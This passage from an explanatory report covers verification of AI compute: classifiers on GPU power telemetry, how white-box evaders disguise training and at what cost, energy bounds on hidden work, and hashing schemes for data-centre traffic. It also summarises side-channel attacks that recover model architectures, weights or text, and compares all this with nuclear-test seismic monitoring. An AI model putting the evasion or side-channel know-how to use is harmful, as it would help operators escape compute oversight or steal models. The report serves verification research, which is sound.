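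In the blog post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, Simone Gargiulo, who released the labelled H200 traces, disputes the word "disaster". Gargiulo argues that states which distrust each other will each insist on inspecting any detector that could accuse them, so an operator would receive the detector under the terms of the agreement and would not need to steal it. In Gargiulo's view, designers should therefore assume a white-box evader from the start and look for signals that are physically difficult to disguise.

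Gargiulo would publish the metrics and the algorithm and keep secret only the measurement times and the random draws that decide what to sample. These secrets would act as the key under Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

Which position is right depends on who is checking whom. A cloud company that monitors its own customers doesn't need to show them its classifier, and a leak really would resemble a theft. When governments check each other, Gargiulo's position is more convincing. Openness also helps with a danger that Rahman and Tajdari mention in a footnote, that an infiltrator could replace the classifier with a doctored one. If both sides hold a reference copy, either can check that the classifier in use still matches it.

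Gargiulo acknowledges that making evasion expensive will not deter everyone. An actor preparing for catastrophic misuse may accept the extra cost and delay. Against such actors, Gargiulo puts more hope in location checks, chip registries and remote shut-off. Gargiulo notes that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete verification system that resists evasion and lets both sides audit it.

The dispute matters only if the telemetry is genuine, because forged or replayed readings can fool any classifier, public or secret. The follow-up project proposed on Manifund would add external sensors for that reason.

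A second sensor can also catch an evader who has prepared only for the first. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall during 49 of their workloads. Everything except the GPU drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts during four of the disguises. The GPU's telemetry does not include that extra power, so an evader who tested a disguise only against a copy of the classifier would not discover it.

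### What repeated looks can achieve

A verifier need not rely on a single window. If each look has a chance d of detecting the evader, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n looks is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

The detector catches the most successful white-box disguise in 6 per cent of looks. At that rate, a verifier who looks ten times catches 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46 per cent, of evaders. If the rate is 43 per cent per look, the verifier catches 99.6 per cent. By this calculation, repeated looks make even a badly compromised detector useful.

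However, false alarms accumulate in the same way. With Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent per window, ten independent looks would flag 27 per cent of honest operators at least once. A verifier could instead wait for three flags in ten looks before acting:

| Rule | Honest operators flagged | Evaders caught at 6% per look | Evaders caught at 43% per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag in ten looks | 27% | 46% | 99.6% |
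| Three flags in ten looks | 0.3% | 2% | 88% |

The stricter rule still catches most evaders who face a 43 per cent detection rate, but almost none who face a 6 per cent rate. More looks would help only if they are independent.

There is good reason to doubt that the looks are independent. An average of 43 per cent could mean that every evader has a 43 per cent chance of being caught at each look, or that the detector always catches 43 evaders in 100 and never catches the other 57. In the second case, a thousand looks would catch no more evaders than one. Rahman and Tajdari report averages, which fit either case. Their neighbouring windows share half their data, so at least those are not independent.

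Secret sampling times help with a different problem, which is that an operator could schedule training around the checks. Suppose an operator trains half the time, and the verifier examines ten random windows with a 43 per cent chance of recognising any training under way. Each check detects training with probability 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.215, so ten independent checks catch about 91 per cent of such operators. An operator who knew the times could escape detection by running only permitted work during them.

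Telemetry is easy enough to read continuously, so keeping the timing of checks secret is more useful for those that take a lot of labor or computing, such as visits by inspectors or re-running a sample of the declared work.

### Repeated looks in the facility-power simulation

Kimpson and colleagues tested repeated observation in their simulations of a whole facility's power use. Their evader knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the meter's specification, and doesn't know only the random noise in the readings. They treat this white-box case as normal, as Gargiulo recommends.

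The detector checks five-minute windows for the rhythm of training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window. The main comparison covered eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector caught at least 95 per cent of windows at 43 of them. The most successful disguise, a variant tested separately, hid training in 73 per cent of windows. An hour contains 12 windows, so if the windows were independent, the verifier would catch 1 − 0.73¹², or about 98 per cent, of evaders using this disguise within an hour and practically all of them within a day.

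The simulated results were much lower. Of 200 day-long runs with this disguise, the verifier caught 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent after the full day.

Part of the difference comes from a stricter standard for raising an alarm. A day contains 288 windows. If the windows were independent and each had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a verifier who acted on any single flag would accuse about 94 per cent of honest facilities every day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore set the false-alarm rate for a whole run at 0.1 per cent. The 73 per cent and the 87 per cent come from tests with different false-alarm settings, so they can't be combined as if they came from one test.

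The test for a whole run adds up weak evidence. For each window, the verifier calculates p, roughly the share of permitted windows that look at least as much like training. It converts p into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 gives a multiplier of 5, while an unremarkable window with p = 0.5 gives about 0.7. The verifier multiplies these values through the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough to trigger it (5⁵ = 3,125). During permitted work the product tends to shrink, and it passed 1,000 in only 3 of 2,000 simulated days.

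The stricter standard delays detection, but some runs would escape for another reason, however long the verifier watched. In 25 of the 200 runs, the product did not grow on average. Each simulated run keeps the same basic pace and background work all day, so a run that is hard to recognise in one window tends to be hard to recognise in the next. The 27 per cent average combines runs that the detector recognises easily with runs that it hardly ever recognises.

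The simulation drew the pace of each run at random, but an operator with a copy of the detector could test a planned run in advance and go ahead only if it was hard to detect. The 87 per cent figure may therefore be too optimistic about catching such an operator, even though the simulated evader already knows the detector.

Such an operator would still need more computing to disguise the training. The disguise that hid 73 per cent of windows needed 93 per cent more computing to train a model to the same quality, or 81 per cent more after Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training to suit it. Another disguise hid 55 per cent of windows and needed 267 per cent more, and the verifier caught every run within six hours. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much extra computing was needed for the white-box disguises that gave their 6 per cent figure.

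Publishing the detector would not reduce the overhead of these disguises, but the overhead figures come from a model with 30 million parameters and could be quite different for a large one. The detection rates are also uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference's power use, and false alarms at a real facility could come in clusters, which the run-level test does not account for.

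### How much computing a power reading can miss

The same three researchers studied a different limit in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. There the verifier tries to work out how much work a chip did from the total energy it consumed, whereas the facility detector is designed to identify the kind of work. The analysis favors the verifier by assuming that they have a perfect meter and know that the declared work ran in the declared number format.

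The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and a power meter measures none of these. On an NVIDIA A100, each operation of the declared type used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could produce, so hidden work can go undetected if the total stays within that range.

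Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The largest amount of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, as a multiple of that capacity, is the smaller of two limits:

β = min[ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b, (1 − h) × γ ]

The first limit, on energy, divides the uncertainty about the declared work's energy, r_high − r_low per operation, by r_hidden, the least energy that a hidden operation can use. The term b accounts for uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from its calculations. The second limit is on time, because hidden work must fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Here γ is the speed of the fastest hidden operations relative to the declared ones.

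The measurements gave r_hidden = 0.51 picojoules and b of about 0.26, and the chip's published speeds give γ = 2. The worst case for the verifier occurs when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden computing of up to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip performs some simpler operations faster than the declared ones.

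This is an upper bound that assumes every uncertainty favours the evader at once. In an experiment with pairs of runs that used the same total energy, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this chip lies between the two figures.

Extra information can greatly lower the bound. It falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware and also knows the monitored chip's clock speed and where its data sit in memory. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI calculations the researchers measured, and to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume that the chip was already active and loaded with data. These conditions are hard to meet. No verifier can yet check the clock speed independently, and without it, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1.

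Keeping measurement data secret would not lower any of these bounds, because different amounts of computing can physically use the same energy, and anyone with an A100 can measure the ranges. Secrecy might make it harder for a less capable evader to get close to the limit, but a verifier could not rely on that when deciding how much hidden work to allow for. Publishing the ranges would be more useful, since both sides could then agree in advance how large an energy discrepancy should trigger an investigation.

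## Measurements from working data centres: withheld, published or kept by the operator

Gargiulo and Kulp ran open-weight models on a test chip, so their recordings held no business secrets. Telemetry from a working data centre is harder to release because it describes real customers, their spending and sometimes their models, and the people who want to study it usually don't own it.

### The TRACE study and its missing raw data

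TRACE (Telemetry Rules for Accelerator-Cluster Evidence) is a 2026 study of when an auditor can use data-centre telemetry to establish that a large training run took place, rule one out, or identify who was responsible. Its researchers worked with two real cases. In the first, they ran a schedule of test workloads on a cluster that someone else administers, while a program recorded telemetry in the background. In the second, they used account records from a computing provider.

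The public repository, *TRACE artifact*, holds no raw data from either case:

| Part of the study | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Code, rules, definitions of 15 observable quantities, 60 software tests | Drafts and review records |
| Synthetic cases | The generator and all 20,284 cases it produced | Nothing |
| Test cluster | Recording program, workload scripts, schedule, labels, calculated results | Several gigabytes of raw telemetry |
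| Provider accounts | Coarse values, the meaning of each field, assumed chip speeds | The account records |

The two omissions have different causes. The operator of the test cluster agreed to the study but not to publication of the telemetry. Another project could avoid this by asking for both permissions at the start. However, an operator might refuse permission to publish, and probably cannot consent on behalf of its customers.

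Permission would not solve the problem with the account records. The TRACE researchers concluded that removing names and account numbers would still leave rows that a reader could trace to a customer through rare hardware, times, the layout of the machines, costs, or a combination of these. A made-up example shows how quickly such clues add up. Suppose a provider has 5,000 customers. One in 50 rents a certain new chip, one in 20 started a large job in a certain week, and one in ten spent a certain amount. If these facts are independent, the number of customers who would match all three by chance is:

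5,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.5

Anyone who knew these three things about a company, perhaps from a press release and an invoice, could probably find its row and read the rest. Large training runs are especially easy to identify because few customers rent thousands of the newest chips at once, and auditors most want to study these runs.

Outsiders can still read the rules, run the tests and regenerate the synthetic cases. They can also run the released recording program and workloads on their own cluster and see whether they get similar results. But they can't repeat the analysis of the original run, which, according to the repository, can be audited "but not re-executed". If the recording program failed for an hour, or a script read the wrong file, the released results might not show it. For the provider accounts, readers have to trust that the coarse values summarise the records correctly.

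The assumed chip speeds are easier to examine. Several are peak figures that a chip reaches only with a low-precision number format and a special shortcut, so they overstate how much computing the hardware could have done. Overestimating is the cautious choice for an auditor setting an upper limit. The TRACE researchers say they did not rely on these speeds to rule out training anywhere.

The 20,284 synthetic cases can't replace the missing telemetry, because their expected answers come from the same constants that the program tests against. If a rule flagged every site with more than 1,000 chips, for example, a synthetic site with 1,001 chips would be labelled "flag", and the program's output would match that label even if 1,000 were a poor threshold. A match therefore shows that the code does what its designers intended, but not how often the rules would catch a real training run. This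 limitation is stated plainly in the repository.

### What recordings can reveal about a model

Account records may identify a customer, and physical recordings may also expose the customer's model. The risk differs greatly between a model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), its weights, and the text it handles.

A model's architecture is the easiest detail to recover. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues needed a sensor at the GPU's power cable to recover it (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*). By 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues could recover complete architectures from several metres away (*Peering inside the black-box*).

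An attacker may not need a sensor to identify a model's design. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used the power and temperature readings that a data-centre GPU, the NVIDIA A40, reports to any ordinary user. From two minutes of readings, taken seven times a second, their classifiers identified the correct family of language model 95 per cent of the time and the correct family of vision model 91 per cent of the time. They also identified the number of layers and of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) in every test. The classifiers chose among designs they had already learned, so the results don't show that an attacker could reconstruct an unfamiliar one.

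NVIDIA responded that operators should switch off telemetry for security-sensitive uses, including some cases in which several customers share a GPU. A verifier would want those same readings. An operator could hide them from other customers and send them to the verifier over a protected channel, but open release would remove that protection. Releasing a coarser copy of a recording might not protect a model either, because only seven readings a second were enough to reveal the model's family in the experiment.

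Stealing weights is much harder. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered weights from a two-layer network on a small GPU made for robots and similar devices, using a probe held close to the chip. In more exploratory tests, they detected a GPU's emissions from a metre away, through glass, while it ran a language model. But Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, found that such attacks scale badly, even in simulations with perfect measurements. To make a copy of an image classifier as accurate as the original, the attacker needed 5,000 recordings for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11, while 200,000 were not enough for one with 21. Recovering the key of a standard cipher in the same way takes fewer than ten. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

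A busy chip answers millions of requests, so the number of recordings needed is not much of a barrier, but the attacker also has to know the model's input for each one. Qaiss and colleagues say that fully recovering exact weights under realistic conditions remains unsolved, and commercial language models are far larger than the networks they tested. One reason for caution is that many companies adapt a public model by changing only a small share of its weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would then need only that share.

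Text can leak too, though the clearest demonstration used a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the computer's electromagnetic emissions while it ran a language model with about a billion parameters. After making 2,415 recordings of each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", they could identify which one the model had just produced with 97.2 per cent accuracy. For words absent from their training examples, the right word was among their top 100 guesses, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, 67 per cent of the time. They could also recover the gist of users' prompts. The computer was handling one request at a time, whereas a data-centre GPU usually handles many at once, which should make the text harder to separate.

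| What the researchers recovered | Where the recordings came from | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model family, layers and attention heads | Telemetry from a data-centre GPU | 7 |
| Words and the gist of prompts | Probe on a Raspberry Pi 5 | About 500 million |
| Weights of a two-layer network | Probe on a small GPU | 20 billion |

The proposed verification detectors use between one and ten million readings a second. Readings at that rate most clearly risk exposing a model's architecture, and seem less likely to expose text or weights.

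In both *Energon* and the Raspberry Pi study, the attackers began by collecting labelled recordings on equipment they controlled. Anyone can do this with an open model, so a public dataset of recordings from open models saves attackers only some work. They cannot make labelled recordings of a private model themselves and would have to get them from its owner. This is a good reason for companies not to release such recordings openly, even while theft of weights remains impractical.

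### Kestrel: energy data with a second use

Public laboratories have less to protect. In March 2026 the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) released about a gigabyte of power profiles from AI work on its Kestrel supercomputer, with five or ten readings a second. Each profile comes with notes on whether the job was training or inference, whether the model produced text or images, which dataset it used and how many of Kestrel's computers took part.

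The laboratory released the profiles for energy planning, and its description of them doesn't mention verification, but they suit verification quite well. The detector built by Kimpson and colleagues needs at least two readings a second, and Rahman and Tajdari used one reading a second. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another study of detection, also uses a GPU's power draw over time, but its recordings come from a single GPU. Kestrel's profiles include jobs that ran on several computers at once, which the public H200 recordings lack.

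The description lists no disguised workloads, so the data can show how a detector classifies honest work but not whether it would detect disguised work. The collection also includes power profiles for a whole facility, but the laboratory generated these with a computer model, so a detector that did well on them might have learned the model's assumptions.

Energy data does not always have this second use. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory, measured at one-minute intervals. Planners can see from these readings that the server peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts, well below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2, but the readings would be of little help to a verifier. The server typically drew 7.92 kilowatts while training a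 language model and 7.97 during a stress test that trained nothing. A roughly once-a-second pulse in the power would distinguish the two, but readings a minute apart cannot show it, whereas Kestrel's readings are 300 to 600 times as frequent.

Whether an energy dataset can also be used for verification therefore depends largely on its sampling rate, whatever its publisher intended. For Kestrel this seems harmless, since the laboratory ran the jobs itself and verification researchers gain free data. A commercial operator that gave grid planners equally detailed profiles of its customers' jobs would take a greater risk, because the *Energon* attack worked with readings at about the same rate. Planners could often manage with one reading a minute, but even those readings can reveal something about how a company trains its models. When Latif and colleagues increased the number of images processed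 in each step from 512 to 4,096, typical power rose from 4.68 to 6.26 kilowatts. They also report that companies have cut back on the energy data they release, partly because details of how they run their hardware have become a competitive advantage.

### A permanent observatory on public clusters

If companies won't publish their measurements, public institutions could regularly publish their own. Under one proposal, an Open Compute Verification Observatory would collect telemetry from publicly funded clusters, label each recording with the work that produced it, and store the recordings in a shared archive. Researchers would use the archive to build detectors, attack them and compare them across hardware. The Observatory would begin with the readings that GPUs already report and later add power probes, network taps and cryptographic checks on the same machines.

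The argument for starting with public clusters is that a public project training an open model can both record many chips and say what each recording shows. Leading AI companies have enormous clusters but probably won't label their recordings, while independent researchers can label theirs but have only a few chips. The suggested first site is Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. Its users include the developers of Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are already public, so a recording of its training could reveal few secrets.

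The proposal was inspired by Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. In July 2019 Galileo failed for about a week, and officials said almost nothing about the cause. Within about two months, volunteers had set up their own receivers and were publishing what the satellites were doing. They could do this because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the European Union publishes the signal format. GPU telemetry, however, stays inside the data centre unless the operator chooses to send it out. An operator can also forge its own telemetry, whereas nobody was trying to fool Galmon's volunteers.

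The Observatory proposal includes two further objections to voluntary participation. It would make visible only the operators that nobody is worried about, and it might be counterproductive, because a company could join to appear cooperative and then argue that the voluntary scheme was sufficient. According to the proposal, the Observatory would give researchers a public record of how real clusters behave, and give institutions in different countries something to coordinate around before any treaty exists. It would not be meant to verify suspicious operators.

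That reply answers the first objection, because honest recordings from large clusters are scarce and a detector needs them whoever provides them. Whether it answers the second depends on how the Observatory presents its members. The Observatory could state that contributing data is a service to research and not evidence of compliance, but a company might leave that distinction out of its publicity. Inference traces from a research cluster may also be a poor guide to commercial inference, because the cluster probably serves far fewer people than a commercial chatbot.

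TRACE suggests that clusters should obtain consent for publication before they record anything. It also suggests separating the open-model project's jobs from those of other users, whose work would otherwise appear in readings for the whole machine.

### Records that stay with the operator

A commercial operator could instead keep its records and let the verifier check samples of them. Each record gets a cryptographic hash when it is made, and the verifier receives only the hash, which commits the operator to that version of the record. The verifier can then choose hashes at random and ask the operator for the matching records.

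In April 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, described how this could work for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. Every link to the outside world passes through a gateway, which removes variations in the form and timing of the traffic that could carry a hidden message.
2. The gateway computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends the verifier nothing else. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so that it can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
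3. The verifier stores the hashes with their times. The operator stores the full content, with an index of the prompts and answers that belong to each hash.
4. The verifier later picks a hash, and the operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a separate, secure facility.
5. The facility runs the work again, rebuilds the packets and computes their hash. The verifier learns whether it matches but does not see the content, much as with the information barriers designed for nuclear inspections.

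Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next produces 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator has to supply both prompts and both answers, and a single altered word will make the check fail. When many such checks succeed, the verifier gains confidence that the declared work occupied the chips and left little capacity for anything else.

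Random challenges are efficient. If 1 per cent of the records are false and the facility recognises every false record it examines, 300 challenges will find at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Repeated checks of a power trace may all fail for the same reason. Here, however, the verifier draws the samples at random after the operator has committed to the records, so an operator that falsifies a record cannot know in advance whether it will be checked.

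Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of data sent for every token. Over a year of about 31.5 million seconds, the operator would have to keep:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 31,500,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes

That is 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million in hard drives, which they put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high. Larger groups of packets reduce the number of hashes the verifier has to store but increase the work of each check. At the extreme, a single hash for a month of traffic would take a month of computing to verify.

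Small groups also create a privacy problem. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but a verifier can guess the content, hash the guess and compare. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, with nothing unpredictable such as a time stamp beside it, the verifier could prepare all 200,000 answers in advance. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could get through about 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. Ordinary text is predictable, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point. The longest passage the chip could be sure of guessing would then be:

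log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(1,000) ≈ 7 tokens

They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or using hashes that cover many packets. An operator should not treat hashes as safe to hand over, let alone publish, until somebody has done this calculation for its data.

The design has not yet been tested as a working device, and it has bigger weaknesses than guessable hashes. Re-running an AI model does not always reproduce its answers exactly, so the facility must tolerate small differences, which a dishonest operator could use to smuggle information out. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst case of about 40 megabits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. More repeatable computation would reduce this leak. The gateway stops the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre but does not directly prevent the work itself,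 and guards would have to make sure that no other connection exists.

Hashing every exchange takes much more work than clipping a coil to a cable, but *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it is necessary. Knowing how much of a cluster's computing goes to training reveals little about whether the operator is running an unapproved model or using an approved one for a banned purpose. The power detectors might be enough for an agreement that only limits training, but rules about particular models or uses would need evidence about individual jobs.

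A failed check would still be open to dispute, because a hash can fail to match through cheating, a fault in a memory chip or a bug in the checking software. The checks stop deterring cheating if the operator can always blame a fault, and the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and to agree in advance on a series of steps that discloses more at each stage and ends with a finding of error or malice.

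Power and current recordings would need a different check, because two runs of the same job never produce identical readings. The hashes would not match, so a facility that repeated the work would have to judge whether the two recordings were similar enough. The scheme also gives outside researchers no data for improving a detector, so it can replace publication for holding an operator to its records but not for finding faults in the method.

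Hashes could still help a project like TRACE. Researchers who have to withhold raw telemetry can publish its hash alongside their results. An auditor who later gains access could then confirm that the files are unchanged and rerun the analysis.

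## Nuclear test monitoring: open and closed seismic data

Governments and seismologists have argued since 1958 over the measurements that would reveal a secret nuclear test and who may see them. A bomb exploded deep underground may leave no radioactive debris at the surface, so distant monitors depend mainly on the waves it sends through the ground. Earthquakes produce the same kinds of waves, and about ten a day produce signals comparable in size to the one from the first fully contained underground test, which the United States carried out in Nevada in 1957.

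### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. If enough stations record when it arrives, seismologists can calculate where it started. In 1958 they had only one accepted way to tell whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. But background noise often hides that first movement, and the method proved very unreliable, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

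A better method compares the P-wave with the slower waves that spread over the Earth's surface. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose P-waves are equally strong. Seismologists measure both on logarithmic magnitude scales, on which one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. In Nevada, the surface-wave magnitudes of earthquakes were on average 0.8 units higher than those of explosions with the same P-wave magnitude:

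10^0.8 ≈ 6.3

The earthquakes' surface waves were therefore about six times as large as those of the explosions. Depth and location also help distinguish the two. Among events of magnitude 4.5 and above, 90 per cent are clearly earthquakes because they start more than 30 kilometres down or more than 25 kilometres out to sea, and the surface-wave comparison could identify the rest. Seismologists worked this out too late to influence the negotiations of 1958 to 1963.

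### The dispute over small tests

When experts from East and West met in Geneva in July 1958, they had recordings of only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1957 Nevada test with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (kt), or 1,700 tons of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission had announced that stations detected it no more than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 after scientists who knew the data protested. The experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. In January 1959, US negotiators reported that this threshold was closer to 20 kt, based on new tests in Nevada.

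Scientists from both sides met again late that year to discuss the new recordings. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they drew opposite conclusions from the same data. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, and the Americans kept them. The two sides then fitted different formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

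United States: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) × log Y

A network that could identify events only down to magnitude 4.2 would miss tests smaller than 1 kt by the Soviet formula, and tests up to about 3.5 kt by the American one. The choice of formula also changed the number of earthquakes that monitors would have to rule out. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

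Every scientist at the talks took his own government's side, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. Barth found no sign in the official records that either delegation argued in bad faith. Sharing the recordings did not settle the dispute because there were so few that the result depended on which ones were counted.

Later tests showed that no single formula was right. A 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada, roughly midway between the two estimates, but about 4.45 at what became the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries the waves better. The US estimates were much too pessimistic about whether monitoring could work. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion. By the early 1970s it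 was apparent that the true number was about zero.

### A US theory of concealment

At the 1959 talks, the Americans also presented a theory about how a state could cheat. Physicists at RAND had calculated that setting off an underground explosion in a suitable place could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. If they were right, the planned network could miss a bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

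Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, had suggested the research. But Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a ban, was one of the two physicists who presented it in Geneva, so the disclosure was not simply an attempt to wreck the talks. Bethe later recalled that the Soviet delegates seemed stunned to learn that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend time and money looking for ways around it. The talks ended without a joint statement, and in February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more.

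The theory was one of several obstacles. The new Nevada data had already weakened confidence in the network, and the Soviet Union suspected that on-site inspections would be used for spying. By early 1963 it was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

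The negotiators heard the theoretical maximum long before anyone knew how hard it would be to achieve. A US panel concluded in March 1959 that a tenfold reduction was more likely. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the theory but pointed to a factor below 300. A later project planned to test the theory with a 100-ton explosion for $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the site. Richards and Zavales judge the method much less practical than people believed in 1963.

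Governments still worry about concealed nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The experiment imitated a concealed test of the kind China is alleged to have carried out (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

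### The open network of the 1960s

The concealment theory also helped improve detection. The panel that examined it in 1959 recommended a large research programme and modern instruments for 100 to 200 of the world's existing seismic stations. US government spending on seismology then rose more than thirtyfold.

The US Defense Department funded the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, and a civilian agency, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, installed and ran it. The network began with 123 stations, most of them outside the United States and many at universities and other research institutions. Before then, seismic records were usually on paper, and people outside the institution that owned them rarely saw them. All the network's stations had the same six seismometers, and each record began and ended with a calibration pulse so that researchers could compare signals from different stations.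 A central office microfilmed the records and distributed copies to researchers in the United States and abroad.

*The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, a National Academies panel report from the 1970s, states that the number of earthquakes seismologists routinely located, and the precision of the locations, improved by a factor of three to five in the 1960s. Seismologists also use records from many stations to work out which way a fault slipped, and inconsistencies in those results fell from about 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent once the network's data became available. The network also let seismologists routinely apply the surface-wave comparison worldwide, down to about magnitude 4.5. That would probably have been enough to monitor the 4.75 limit proposed in 1960, although Richards and Zavales think the network would have needed more stations to cover Europe and Asia properly.

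Openness and better instruments arrived together, so it is hard to say how much of this came from each. The best evidence for openness is that much of the early work on surface waves came from a university laboratory, Columbia's Lamont observatory, rather than from the government officials who had advised the negotiators. By contrast, a 1971 study that showed the method working on explosions below magnitude 4 in Nevada remained unreleased for several years.

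The network was poorly maintained even though its data were open. The Defense Department stopped funding it in the late 1960s, and by the mid-1970s three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. The panel asked for at least $860,000 a year to keep the network running. Its old records are still in use, and *World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network* (Peterson and Hutt, 2014) is a guide for people who work with them.

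### Three levels of access today

| System | Who runs it | Who gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence systems | Individual governments | The government and whomever it chooses to tell |
| International Monitoring System | Host countries, coordinated by the treaty organisation in Vienna | All countries that have signed the treaty, and approved researchers |
| Open academic networks | Universities and scientific agencies | Anyone |

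In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center looks for nuclear explosions on behalf of the intelligence services. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 allows a country to use secret data from its own monitoring, including to support a request for an inspection.

The treaty also set up the International Monitoring System, which has more than 300 facilities. Some detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and others sample the air for radioactive material. Fifty primary seismic stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send it on request. The primary stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

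The Global Seismographic Network is an open system that its scientific users help to govern. *GSN Review 2015* (2015), by IRIS, the university consortium that managed the network, attributes the enormous use of the data to the users' role in governance.

The treaty gives member countries "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", raw and processed (CTBTO, 2022). The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system, must protect confidential information about civil and military sites that it learns through verification. Under another clause, the treaty does not restrict the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. None of these provisions requires the CTBTO to publish anything.

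The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but the 187 countries that have signed it already receive its monitoring data. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes the data as belonging to those countries, which decide for themselves whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. A small country may lack the specialists to make that judgement, so the CTBTO also runs training and helps members set up their own data centres.

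### How outside researchers apply

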